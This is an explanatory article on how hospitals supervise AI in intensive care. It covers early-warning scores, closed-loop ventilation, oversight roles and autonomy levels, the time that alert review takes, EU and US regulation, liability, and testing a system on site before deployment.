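# Human supervision of adaptive AI in intensive care

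## Intensive care AI and the need for supervision

Human supervision of AI in intensive care means checking a system's outputs, tracing its errors, and stopping or changing it when it goes wrong. An intensive care unit treats a hospital's sickest patients, whose lungs, heart, kidneys or brain are failing or may soon fail. Many cannot breathe or maintain their blood pressure without machines and drugs, and nurses and doctors stay nearby day and night.

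A monitor beside each bed shows the patient's heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure, which is often measured beat by beat through a thin tube in an artery. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe well enough alone. Pumps deliver sedatives, insulin and vasopressors, which tighten the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, into the veins at rates that staff change hour by hour and sometimes minute by minute. The body clears the common vasopressor noradrenaline within minutes, so a wrong pump rate or an empty syringe can make a patient's blood pressure drop almost at once. If a ventilator fault cuts off oxygen, the brain suffers damage within minutes.

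AI is attractive in intensive care mainly because this equipment produces more data than anyone can follow. Kildal (2026), a doctor in the specialty, writes in *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* that much of the information is scattered across separate systems and that clinicians can process only a fraction of it.

### The kinds of system

An early-warning model estimates a patient's risk of deterioration and raises an alert when the risk exceeds a set threshold. The American company Epic builds one widely available example, the Epic Deterioration Index, into its electronic health records. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, the index combines vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age into a score that is updated every 15 minutes. Hospitals mostly run it on ordinary wards, where a high score can trigger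 a call to a rapid response team, made up of intensive care staff who go to deteriorating patients outside intensive care.

A treatment recommender proposes a treatment or dose, which a clinician accepts, changes or rejects. *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) describes a hypothetical one for patients on a ventilator after heart surgery. It would use reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the sequence of actions with the best eventual result, and would suggest changes to the ventilator settings, aiming to reduce deaths within 90 days.

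A closed-loop device monitors the patient and adjusts treatment itself, without anyone approving each step. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on some commercial ventilators, works this way. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, staff choose a preset for the patient's condition. The target oxygen saturation is 92 to 96% in the normal preset and 95 to 99% in the one for brain injury. The ventilator continuously measures oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and adjusts the oxygen supply, the pressure, and the size and rate of the breaths to stay on target. Staff can override the presets at any time.

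Language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly help with paperwork and communication. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues, 2026) lists documentation and summarising information among their uses. A typical use would be condensing a week of notes for the doctor taking over a shift. The model would not recommend treatment, but a patient could still be harmed if the summary left out a drug allergy.

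*Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies published between July 2020 and June 2024. Only 25 (2%) ran a model in a clinical environment, and in five of those the staff never saw the results. Forty-nine models aimed to recommend treatment, but none had gone beyond validation. None of the 30 studies of language models or the 40 studies of reinforcement learning had brought a model into the clinical workflow.

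The 2% somewhat understates current use. The reviewers left out models that also covered patients outside intensive care, such as Epic's hospital-wide tools, and their search ended more than two years ago. They also counted studies, not installed products. For treatment recommenders, though, little seems to have changed. In October 2026 de Lazzaro and colleagues still described the evidence for reinforcement learning on ventilators as largely retrospective, meaning researchers had tested the systems on old records. Early-warning models and closed-loop ventilators are now in clinical use, while treatment recommenders that learn from data are mainly at the research stage.

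### What "adaptive" can mean

Adaptive support ventilation (ASV) responds to changes in the patient, but it does so by fixed rules. The ventilator uses published formulas to calculate the combination of breath size and breathing rate that requires the least effort, and these formulas do not change as it treats more patients. From here on, "adaptive system" means an AI system whose own behaviour changes after installation, which excludes ASV.

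The mildest such change is tuning a system to its site. When RWJBarnabas tried out the Epic index at its main hospital, a committee looked at how often alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, the team adjusted the tool because it was oversensitive, then settled on three score tiers: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59, and red from 60. Another hospital using the same software might set the red threshold at 70, in which case a patient with a score of 65 would bring an urgent team response at RWJBarnabas but none there.

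Periodic updates go further, because the model itself changes. One example is CONCERN, an early-warning model that uses nurses' record-keeping as its input. The registry entry for its trial, reproduced on the website Syfrah, describes a plan for three successive versions of about three months each, with the second and third refined based on continuous monitoring. Between updates, such a system can be a locked model, which gives the same output for the same input until someone installs a new version. A supervisor can therefore test each version before it goes live and check afterwards which version was running on a given night.

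Continuous learning removes that convenience. The model alters its own parameters as new patients' data arrive, and no moment of installation exists at which anyone could test or approve the change. Whoever checked the model on Monday may have a different one by Friday. In intensive care this appears to be confined to research. (Reinforcement learning sounds like the same thing, but in this field it usually means that a model learned from a stored set of old records. Once trained, it can be as locked as any other.)

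### How good is a model? One table

Supervisors judge early-warning models by a few measures, defined here with an invented example. Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, 50 of whom later deteriorate.

| | Average predicted risk | Patients | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30% | 135 | 40 | 95 |
| No alert | 1% | 865 | 10 | 855 |
| All | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

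Sensitivity is the share of the patients who deteriorated for whom the model raised an alert, in this case 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, in this case 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten alerts are false. A sales brochure may report only one of these two measures.

AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not. Pairing each of the 50 patients who deteriorated with each of the 950 who did not gives 47,500 pairs. In 34,200 of them (40 × 855), only the patient who deteriorated had an alert, so the ranking is right. In 950 (10 × 95), only the other patient had an alert, so the ranking is wrong. In the remaining 12,350, both patients or neither had an alert, and each of these ties counts as half a point. The AUROC is therefore (34,200 + 6,175) ÷ 47,500, or 0.85,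 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A real model gives finer scores than "alert" and "no alert", so it has fewer ties, but the calculation is the same.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and how often the event happens. It is good here. Among 135 patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 41 would be expected to deteriorate, and 40 did. If a fault doubled every predicted risk, the order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but every risk on the screen would be wrong and far more patients might cross the alert threshold.

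Positive predictive value also depends on how many patients deteriorate. Suppose the same model is used in a unit where only 20 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, and it still detects the same share of them and raises false alerts for the same share of the others. It would then give 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, and its positive predictive value would fall from 30% to 14% even though the model had not changed.

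De Lazzaro and colleagues report that AUROCs generally range from about 0.80 to over 0.90 for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and for judging the risk of acute respiratory distress syndrome (a severe lung failure). They add that performance drops when researchers test the models on patients from elsewhere. Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues (2024), in *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care*, point out that even a model that ranks patients well can miss too many cases or raise too many false alarms if its threshold is badly chosen.

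Even the ranking of tools can change from one hospital to another. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early-warning scores on ward patients in seven hospitals in and around New Haven. The Epic index fell short in that comparison, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short*, while the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can add up by hand, reached an AUROC of 0.831. The same article cites a study at Vanderbilt University in which the Epic index outperformed the National Early Warning Score. An AUROC describes how a model performed in a particular place, so a hospital that relies on a figure from elsewhere may be overconfident in it.

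### The case for using these systems

None of these measures shows whether patients do better. The strongest evidence on that comes from randomised trials, which assign the tool by chance so that the groups should otherwise be alike. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten such trials, with about 100,000 patients in total. Eight showed a gain in at least one measure of the care process, such as recognising deterioration sooner or keeping to a protocol. Two showed lower mortality, one with a sepsis prediction model and one with a machine-learning early-warning system. Most of the trials showed no consistent effect on patient outcomes.

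Only five of the ten tested AI; the rest tested other computerised decision support, so the eight process gains cannot all be credited to AI. The reviewers also found that trial reports often omitted the version of the algorithm, the origin of its data or how clinicians and the system worked together. These omissions are serious for an adaptive system, because if a trial shows fewer deaths but nobody recorded which version ran, a hospital cannot know whether it is about to install the version that produced the benefit.

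NEJM Journal Watch reports that investigators in the CONCERN trial randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions. In the units that used the model, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, against 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. That is a large effect for software. But the trial was not limited to intensive care, and if the investigators kept to their plan of three versions, the result reflects a series of models and the work of the people refining them.

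*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) describes a large trial of a closed-loop device, in which investigators in the Netherlands and Switzerland compared INTELLiVENT-ASV with careful manual ventilation in 1,201 patients. Out of 28 days, patients spent a median of 16.7 alive and off the ventilator with the device and 16.3 without it, a difference in the main outcome that could easily be due to chance. The quality of ventilation was better with the device. As The Bottom Line notes, the comparison group had expert care under strict protocols, so the device might do more good in a hospital with fewer specialists, though nobody has shown that yet.

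In July 2026, Thomas Nahass and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* of 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 New Jersey hospitals that had connected the Epic index to their rapid response teams. RWJBarnabas Health reports that the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it. Rapid response calls rose from 25.3% of hospital stays to 37.5%, and transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

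The study was an unrandomised before-and-after comparison, and other things may have changed between the two periods. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw data and by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, so part of the raw improvement probably came from a change in the mix of patients. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, rightly calls the finding an association. The researchers credit a package of staff education, greater awareness, alerts and automatic calls to the team. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

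That is a decent case for deployment, at least for early warning. It is also a reason to keep people involved, because a score of 60 helps a patient only if a team responds at the bedside.

### Why a person must supervise

People could take part in treatment without supervising the AI. The argument that they must supervise it starts from how hard it is to tell a good output from a bad one.

An AI's output is easy to check for some tasks. Vinnakota and colleagues give the example of software that checks on a chest X-ray whether a breathing tube sits less than 10 millimetres from the point where the windpipe divides. Anyone can measure that distance, and a second program could check the first one's answer. Changes to ventilator settings in a very sick patient are much harder to check. They ask what the "ground truth" would be, the correct answer against which to judge a single change, and there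 isn't a good one. Survival at 90 days is known far too late to help, and it depends on hundreds of other decisions. Often the best treatment is unknown, or specialists disagree about it. An automatic check needs a correct answer to compare against, so where none exists, a person has to weigh the reasons for a recommendation.

A model can weigh only the considerations that reach it as data. Vinnakota and colleagues list things that training data leave out or cannot encode, including competing priorities and how much risk the treating team will accept. Kildal's group interviews and observes intensive care staff to capture tacit knowledge that records may miss. A nurse may notice that a patient has turned grey, or that a sensor has slipped off a finger. A family may have said an hour ago that their father would not want another operation, and nobody has typed it in yet. Better records would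 narrow this gap but not close it, because people can record only what they have already noticed. CONCERN, for example, predicts deterioration from nurses' own documentation, so it would lose its input without attentive nurses.

A model that has good data and gives good answers on the day it is installed can still get worse when the hospital takes in different patients, changes a laboratory method or adopts a new drug. Specialists call this drift. Pinsky and colleagues warn that even small differences between the data behind a model and the patients it is used on can change its performance substantially and expose patients to harm. With an adaptive system, the model changes as well as the hospital. A bedside supervisor, the clinician who judges single outputs for the patient in front of them, can catch a slipped sensor but is unlikely to notice that false alerts have doubled over several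 months. Detecting changes like this requires a system supervisor, a person or team who watches the system's behaviour across many patients and can change or suspend it.

Last, someone must be responsible for the result. De Lazzaro and colleagues write that AI has no legal autonomy. Who is responsible depends on the country, the system's intended use and the degree of human oversight, but it cannot be the system itself, which cannot explain itself to a family, lose a licence or pay damages. The European Union's AI Act classes many decision-support systems in intensive care as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. In *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026), Andy Anderson, a co-author of the New Jersey study, says that it matters most to patients and families to know that a doctor and a nurse make the final decision.

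This last reason is weaker than it sounds because it shows only that a person should have the authority to refuse, not that they will refuse at the right moment. A hospital could technically meet the requirement by having an exhausted doctor click "accept" forty times a night.

There is evidence for the serious worry that clinicians may not be a reliable check on AI. Pinsky and colleagues note that heavy workloads and fatigue weaken clinicians' awareness of what is going on around them, which is supposed to make them useful as a check. Clinicians may also accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias that researchers have studied by giving them deliberately unsafe advice. False alarms instead encourage clinicians to dismiss alerts, and seven in ten alerts from the model in the table are false.

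Hospitals try to protect their staff from alert fatigue, but limiting alerts can also delay warnings. At Duke University's hospitals, a deterioration model updates its predictions every 20 minutes, but after paging staff about a patient, it sends no more pages about that patient for six hours, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. Fewer pages leave staff less tired when they need to respond. But if a doctor answers a page at midnight and finds the patient well, and the patient then worsens at two, no new page goes out before six, so staff have to notice the change themselves.

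Machines do not tire, which is reason enough to use them for some work. In the closed-loop trial, among the 13% of patients with enough data to judge, the device kept patients out of the most dangerous range of ventilation better than expert staff did. When the target is clear and the ventilator can measure it with each breath, requiring a person to approve every adjustment would probably add delay and little safety. Clinicians are more useful for choosing the target, noticing when it no longer suits the patient, and switching the device off. Their judgement is harder to replace when an AI recommends a drug dose and there is no agreed right answer, so fatigue from answering alerts earlier in the shift matters much more.

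## Who supervises and with what authority

A hospital has to divide supervision among several people, because a nurse who sees that a patient has turned grey usually cannot change the threshold at which a model raises an alert, and the data analyst who can show that the threshold is wrong has usually never met the patient. The division needs to be explicit, because each person may otherwise assume that someone else is watching.

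### Three layers of oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a general scheme for dividing the work of oversight that grew out of a 2025 research seminar. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, so someone must assign people to it, train them and give them a place in the organisation. It is useful when a doctor happens to notice a strange score, but a hospital cannot rely on that as oversight.

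Their scheme separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer includes the job to be done, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. For a sepsis warning, these are recognising sepsis early enough to treat it, the model that predicts it, the nurses and doctors who respond, and the unit's treatment protocol. The oversight layer consists of the people who watch the task layer and can intervene, along with their tools, working hours and reporting lines. Supervisors have to watch more than the model, because an accurate alert can still do harm if the protocol attached to it is wrong for the patient.

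Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three parts:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, which a person can correct or reject before they cause harm. This is the bedside supervisor's work.
- Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many cases, often over days or weeks. It can lead to retraining the model, or to changing how staff use it. This is the system supervisor's work.
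- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A compliance officer might use patients' reports to insist that a model be retrained.

In each part, people follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They can also pass a problem to another part when they lack the power to fix it. The parts are roles, so one person can hold several. For example, a doctor uses the system when responding to a sepsis alert, and oversees it when rejecting the alert and reporting the error.

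The table below applies the scheme to a sepsis warning in an invented 20-bed unit. The frequencies and powers are one reasonable arrangement, not a standard. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a governance framework for AI heart tests, recommends splitting systemic oversight between a named clinical lead and a committee, and the table does the same.

| Oversight | Who watches | What they watch | How often | What they may change |
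|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bedside nurse | Each alert and the patient it concerns | Every alert, day and night | Close the alert, pause an order that follows from it, call a doctor |
| Real-time | Doctor on duty | Alerts that nurses pass on, and the treatment given | Every such alert, and on ward rounds | Start, change or refuse treatment; switch the alerts off overnight in an emergency |
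| Systemic | Clinical lead, with a data analyst | False alerts, missed cases, overrides, calibration | Weekly | Adjust the threshold within agreed limits; suspend the model |
| Systemic | Hospital AI committee | The lead's reports, proposed new versions, differences between patient groups | Quarterly, and before each update | Approve or refuse a version; restrict its use; withdraw it |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Staff training, incident reports, legal and contractual conditions | Monthly, and after any serious incident | Require corrections; report to the regulator |

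For an adaptive system, the committee's most important power is its control over new versions. In the heart-test framework, a vendor may supply updates, but the hospital remains responsible for authorising them locally and keeps its own record of the version in use. Otherwise a unit could spend months learning how far to trust a model and then find that the vendor had replaced it.

The emergency power in the second row is needed when the clinical lead is unavailable. Suppose a laboratory feed fails at three in the morning, while the lead is asleep, and the model starts raising alerts for nearly every patient. If nobody on duty may switch the alerts off, the nurses will probably start ignoring them, including any that are correct.

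Gaube and colleagues tried their template for documenting supervision arrangements on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. This is decent evidence that filling in the template helps people spot gaps, but Gaube and colleagues did not test whether organisations that use it prevent more harm.

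### How much the system may do alone

The bedside supervisor's job also depends on what the hospital lets the system do without approval. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels, from A0 to A4. The examples here are from intensive care.

| Level | Liu and Liu's name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | A screen shows a patient's sepsis risk |
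| A1 | Advisory decision support | Software suggests starting an antibiotic |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Software prepares the order, and a doctor must approve it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | A ventilator adjusts oxygen within limits that staff have set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | A system manages blood pressure for days and adapts its own approach |

Each level applies to a specific action in a specific workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. It might suggest fluids at A1 and prepare blood test orders at A2.

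The supervisor's job changes most between A2 and A3. Up to A2, a clinician authorises each action for the patient concerned. From A3 upwards, the system acts without that approval, so people have to supervise by setting its limits, watching the patient and stopping the system when the limits no longer fit. Liu and Liu propose that hospitals write down what each system may do and under what conditions, and withdraw permission when those conditions are no longer met. Nobody has yet shown that two hospitals would give the same system the same level.

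A system can also move up a level without anyone deciding it should. Liu and Liu require approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who approves prepared orders without reading them is running an A3 system without the fixed limits A3 is supposed to have.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs to understand what is happening, have the power to intervene, have time to do both, and know that supervising is their job. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in which a nurse understood what was happening but lacked the power to intervene.

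Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

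This is one nurse's account, and the hospital would not comment, but it describes a plausible way for oversight to fail. The alert triggered a protocol, which became an order. Hart could see why the order was wrong, but his refusal looked like disobedience, and it succeeded because a doctor happened to be within earshot. A written rule that any nurse may pause an alert-driven order until a doctor has examined the patient would be more dependable. Such rules are often missing. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, which uses real deployments to develop a checklist for Britain's National Health Service, lists unclear procedures for resolving disagreements between clinicians and AI among the recurring problems.

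Understanding a system includes knowing what it cannot detect. For *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) interviewed 35 people who develop, use, manage or regulate AI in English healthcare. One regulator pointed out that a system may recognise a hundred abnormalities without being able to recognise "normal". Similarly, the absence of an alert from a sepsis model does not show that a patient is free of infection. A technology developer warned against sending only low-confidence outputs to a person for checking, because a neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong output.

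Macrae uses "supervisory degradation" to mean inadequate organisational support for the people who supervise automated systems. His interviewees wanted training, a real ability to override outputs, and recognition that supervising a system is different work from using a device. One suggested creating an "AI nurse" role for this work. The interviews took place between 2019 and 2021, and nearly half of the participants were regulators or standard-setters. They are evidence of what informed people worried about, but they don't measure how often supervision breaks down in an intensive care unit.

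More recent accounts from nurses are consistent with this. Wells and Park (2026) wrote *AI Comes for Nursing* for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They say that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' errors. A nurse in that position may reasonably decide that following an alert is safer for her, even when she doubts that it is safer for the patient.

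Nurses can also influence a whole system. UC Davis Health in California tested the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, on a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and that nurses noticed the sickest patients' problems sooner than the device did. Before the launch, she had used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion, but she says managers had few clear answers. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The oversight worked in the end, but it might have worked sooner if someone had been obliged to answer the nurses' questions before the trial began.

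### The time that review takes

Requiring someone to review every alert also commits staff time. Suppose the 20-bed unit gets 24 sepsis alerts in a 12-hour night, the one doctor on duty must review them all, and each review takes five minutes, enough to look at the patient, read the latest results and record a decision. The number of alerts and the review time are assumptions, and a hospital should measure its own.

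Reviewing 24 alerts at 5 minutes each takes 120 minutes, or a sixth of the shift. If the positive predictive value is 30%, as in the earlier example, about 7 alerts are correct and 17 are false, so the doctor spends about 85 minutes on false alarms.

Dividing the time per review by the positive predictive value gives the time spent for each correct alert. Here that is 5 ÷ 0.30, or about 17 minutes. In a unit where the positive predictive value is only 14%, it is about 36 minutes. Seventeen minutes is a small amount of time to spend to catch sepsis hours early. But if the team already suspected sepsis in half of the correctly flagged patients, it spent about 33 minutes for each correct alert that added new information.

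If the doctor can spare only an hour, each alert gets two and a half minutes, regardless of policy. If ten nurses shared the first check, each would spend about 12 minutes a night on it, and the doctor would see only the patients the nurses were worried about. This saves time only if nurses have the authority to close an alert themselves.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to assess each one, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. His figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and Kaiser Permanente says it tests and monitors its tools rigorously.

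System supervisors also need protected time. If an analyst and a clinician together review 20 alerts a week from one model, at 15 minutes per alert, each spends five hours a week on reviews. A hospital with ten such models would need 50 hours a week from each profession, which is more than a full-time post in each, not including time to investigate problems.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these needs legal duties. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

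Article 26 covers organisations that use such systems, including hospitals. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, explain that a hospital must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. A hospital that named Hart as an overseer but punished him for refusing the order would have trouble showing that he had authority. The Act sets no minimum time for reviewing an output, though "support" could reasonably include time.

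Dennstädt and colleagues cite a study for the European Commission in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared for the EU AI Act. Breaching the Act's duties for high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Hospitals now have more time to meet these duties. Dennstädt and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the duties would take effect that August, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in products that the EU already regulates. The second group includes medical devices, so the later date probably applies to most systems in an intensive care unit. Until then, existing EU law on medical devices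 continues to apply to systems that qualify as devices.

In the United States, much depends on whether software counts as a medical device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
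- It supports a health professional's decisions by giving recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that recommends antibiotics and displays the guideline and test results behind its advice could meet the last condition, but one that displays only "sepsis risk: 82%" would be unlikely to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published guidance in 2022 that listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. The agency reasoned that clinicians facing an urgent decision may not have time to review the basis for the software's output. It revised the guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation. However, the agency cannot remove the condition about independent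 review, because it is in the statute.

The exemption lets software avoid the regulator's checks on the ground that a clinician can check it, but the law does not require hospitals to give that clinician time to do so. That is a weak basis for leaving software unregulated in intensive care, where clinicians often have only minutes to decide.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that recommends formal AI governance, staff training and monitoring after deployment. A hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring the guidance.

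### The dispute over the "clinician in the loop"

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026) that this practice shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe.

One paper describes a hypothetical case in which a specialist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the tool's output could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Rejecting it means documenting and justifying the decision not to take a biopsy, reassuring the patient, and facing liability if the tool turns out to be right. The case illustrates a real imbalance, in which agreeing with the tool is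 less work than disagreeing and may be safer for the doctor's career.

A good deal of research supports the critics' doubts that people make good checkers. Gaube and colleagues cite studies in which overseers missed wrong outputs or introduced errors of their own. They also say that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that explaining an AI's output does not guarantee that anyone will understand it or intervene well. Clinicians also have little outside evidence to go on. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market by December 2025, and only three devices had been studied for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Most of these devices have nothing to do with intensive care, and an untested device may work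 well, but a doctor cannot make up for the missing trials by examining one patient closely.

Support for clinician review comes more from argument than from experiments. Technical safeguards do not remove every risk, and some of the facts needed to catch an error are available only at the bedside. Hart's case supports this, since the flag did not prevent an order that took no account of the patient's failing kidneys. Many people who work on healthcare AI agree, and Macrae's interviewees considered active human oversight essential. The lower death rate in the New Jersey study is weaker support, because it does not show that the staff caught the software's mistakes.

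To settle the dispute, researchers would have to compare the same system with and without clinician review and count the errors that reached patients. Studies often omit even basic figures. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found none that reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues are right that a bedside clinician should not be the final guarantor of a system's safety. For example, hospitals across the United States adopted Epic's sepsis model, and later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than its marketing suggested, according to Scientific American. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes and that a second version performs better. No nurse could have established the model's accuracy from her own patients, but her judgement is still needed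 for things that testing cannot reveal, such as a catheter below the collarbone. Removing bedside review because it is unreliable would leave nobody to catch the errors that testing misses.

### Who is liable

In most negligence cases, a court asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonable professional would have in the same circumstances. An AI recommendation may be part of those circumstances, but it does not replace the clinician's judgement. A doctor can therefore be liable for giving a harmful dose that software suggested, if a competent colleague would have seen the error, or for carelessly rejecting a correct warning. A reasonable decision is not negligent just because it turns out badly.

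Doctors may still feel that wrongly overriding an alert carries more legal risk than wrongly following one. After a wrong override, the event log may show a timed warning and the doctor's decision to ignore it, which a lawyer can easily explain to a jury. If the doctor wrongly followed the alert, many colleagues might have done the same. This gives clinicians a reason to follow doubtful outputs. Their best protection when they override an alert is a short note explaining why.

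AI developers and hospitals could be defendants as well as clinicians. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that an issue brief from the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations. The association has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, and its brief does not bind a court. Its division of responsibility is still sensible, because a doctor on a night shift cannot inspect a developer's training data or decide how many staff the hospital employs.

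European law is shifting some of the risk to developers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim against the maker of defective software without proving negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Once the AI Act's postponed duties apply, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become subject to the maker's obligations under that Act.

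In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. If Hart had given the fluids and the woman had died, a court might have decided who owed her family compensation, and a nursing board might have examined his conduct, but neither would necessarily have changed the protocol that turned an alert into an order. Agyei uses the phrase "accountability vacuum" for gaps in how organisations assign such responsibilities and carry them out. Such a gap can exist even when the law is clear about who pays damages, if nobody in the hospital is responsible for preventing the next case.

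### Who watches after launch

Many hospitals may have no one formally responsible for supervising AI after it goes live. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live, but the finding doesn't establish that, because the sample is small and a study can leave out monitoring that the hospital had in place. Still, if formal oversight were routine, at least some of the studies would probably have mentioned it.

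According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI after putting it into use in 2024. Most of those hospitals had no continuous way of detecting drift, so a model could have deteriorated for months in many of them before anyone noticed.

Applying the NHS checklist retrospectively to two AI deployments showed a similar pattern. At launch, preparations for data governance and purchasing were more complete than staff readiness, local testing, and rules for monitoring and stopping the system. Two deployments cannot represent a health service, but the pattern makes sense. A hospital usually needs a contract to buy software, but it can start using the software before deciding who has the authority to stop it.

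Continuing oversight is feasible where a hospital plans for it. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent built into a hospital's electronic records. Its developers combined controlled experiments, scoring of the agent's answers, live feedback from clinicians, technical monitoring and cost tracking in one continuous process. They write that they know of no earlier published example combining all five.

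## Testing the system on site and setting its limits

Supervisors need to know how a system normally behaves in their own hospital to tell when it has gone wrong. A hospital can find this out before the system influences anyone's care. To do so, the hospital has to define the intended use, list the hazards, run the system on current patients without showing the results to anyone treating them, choose an alert threshold, and write down the conditions for suspending the system.

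### Intended use and hazards

A statement of intended use sets out which patients the system covers, what it predicts or recommends, who receives the output and what that person should do next. For example, a sepsis warning system might cover adults who are not yet on antibiotics, predict whether they will develop sepsis within 12 hours, and alert the bedside nurse, who examines the patient and calls a doctor if worried. If managers later use its predictions to decide who can leave intensive care, a supervisor can point to the statement and object that nobody tested the system for that purpose.

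The statement also has to define the event. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested one model against three definitions of sepsis in 198,494 hospital visits. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition most common in research, 0.94 under one based on American hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The share of visits that counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. A hospital that tests under one definition and monitors under another could see performance appear to change even though the model and the patients have not.

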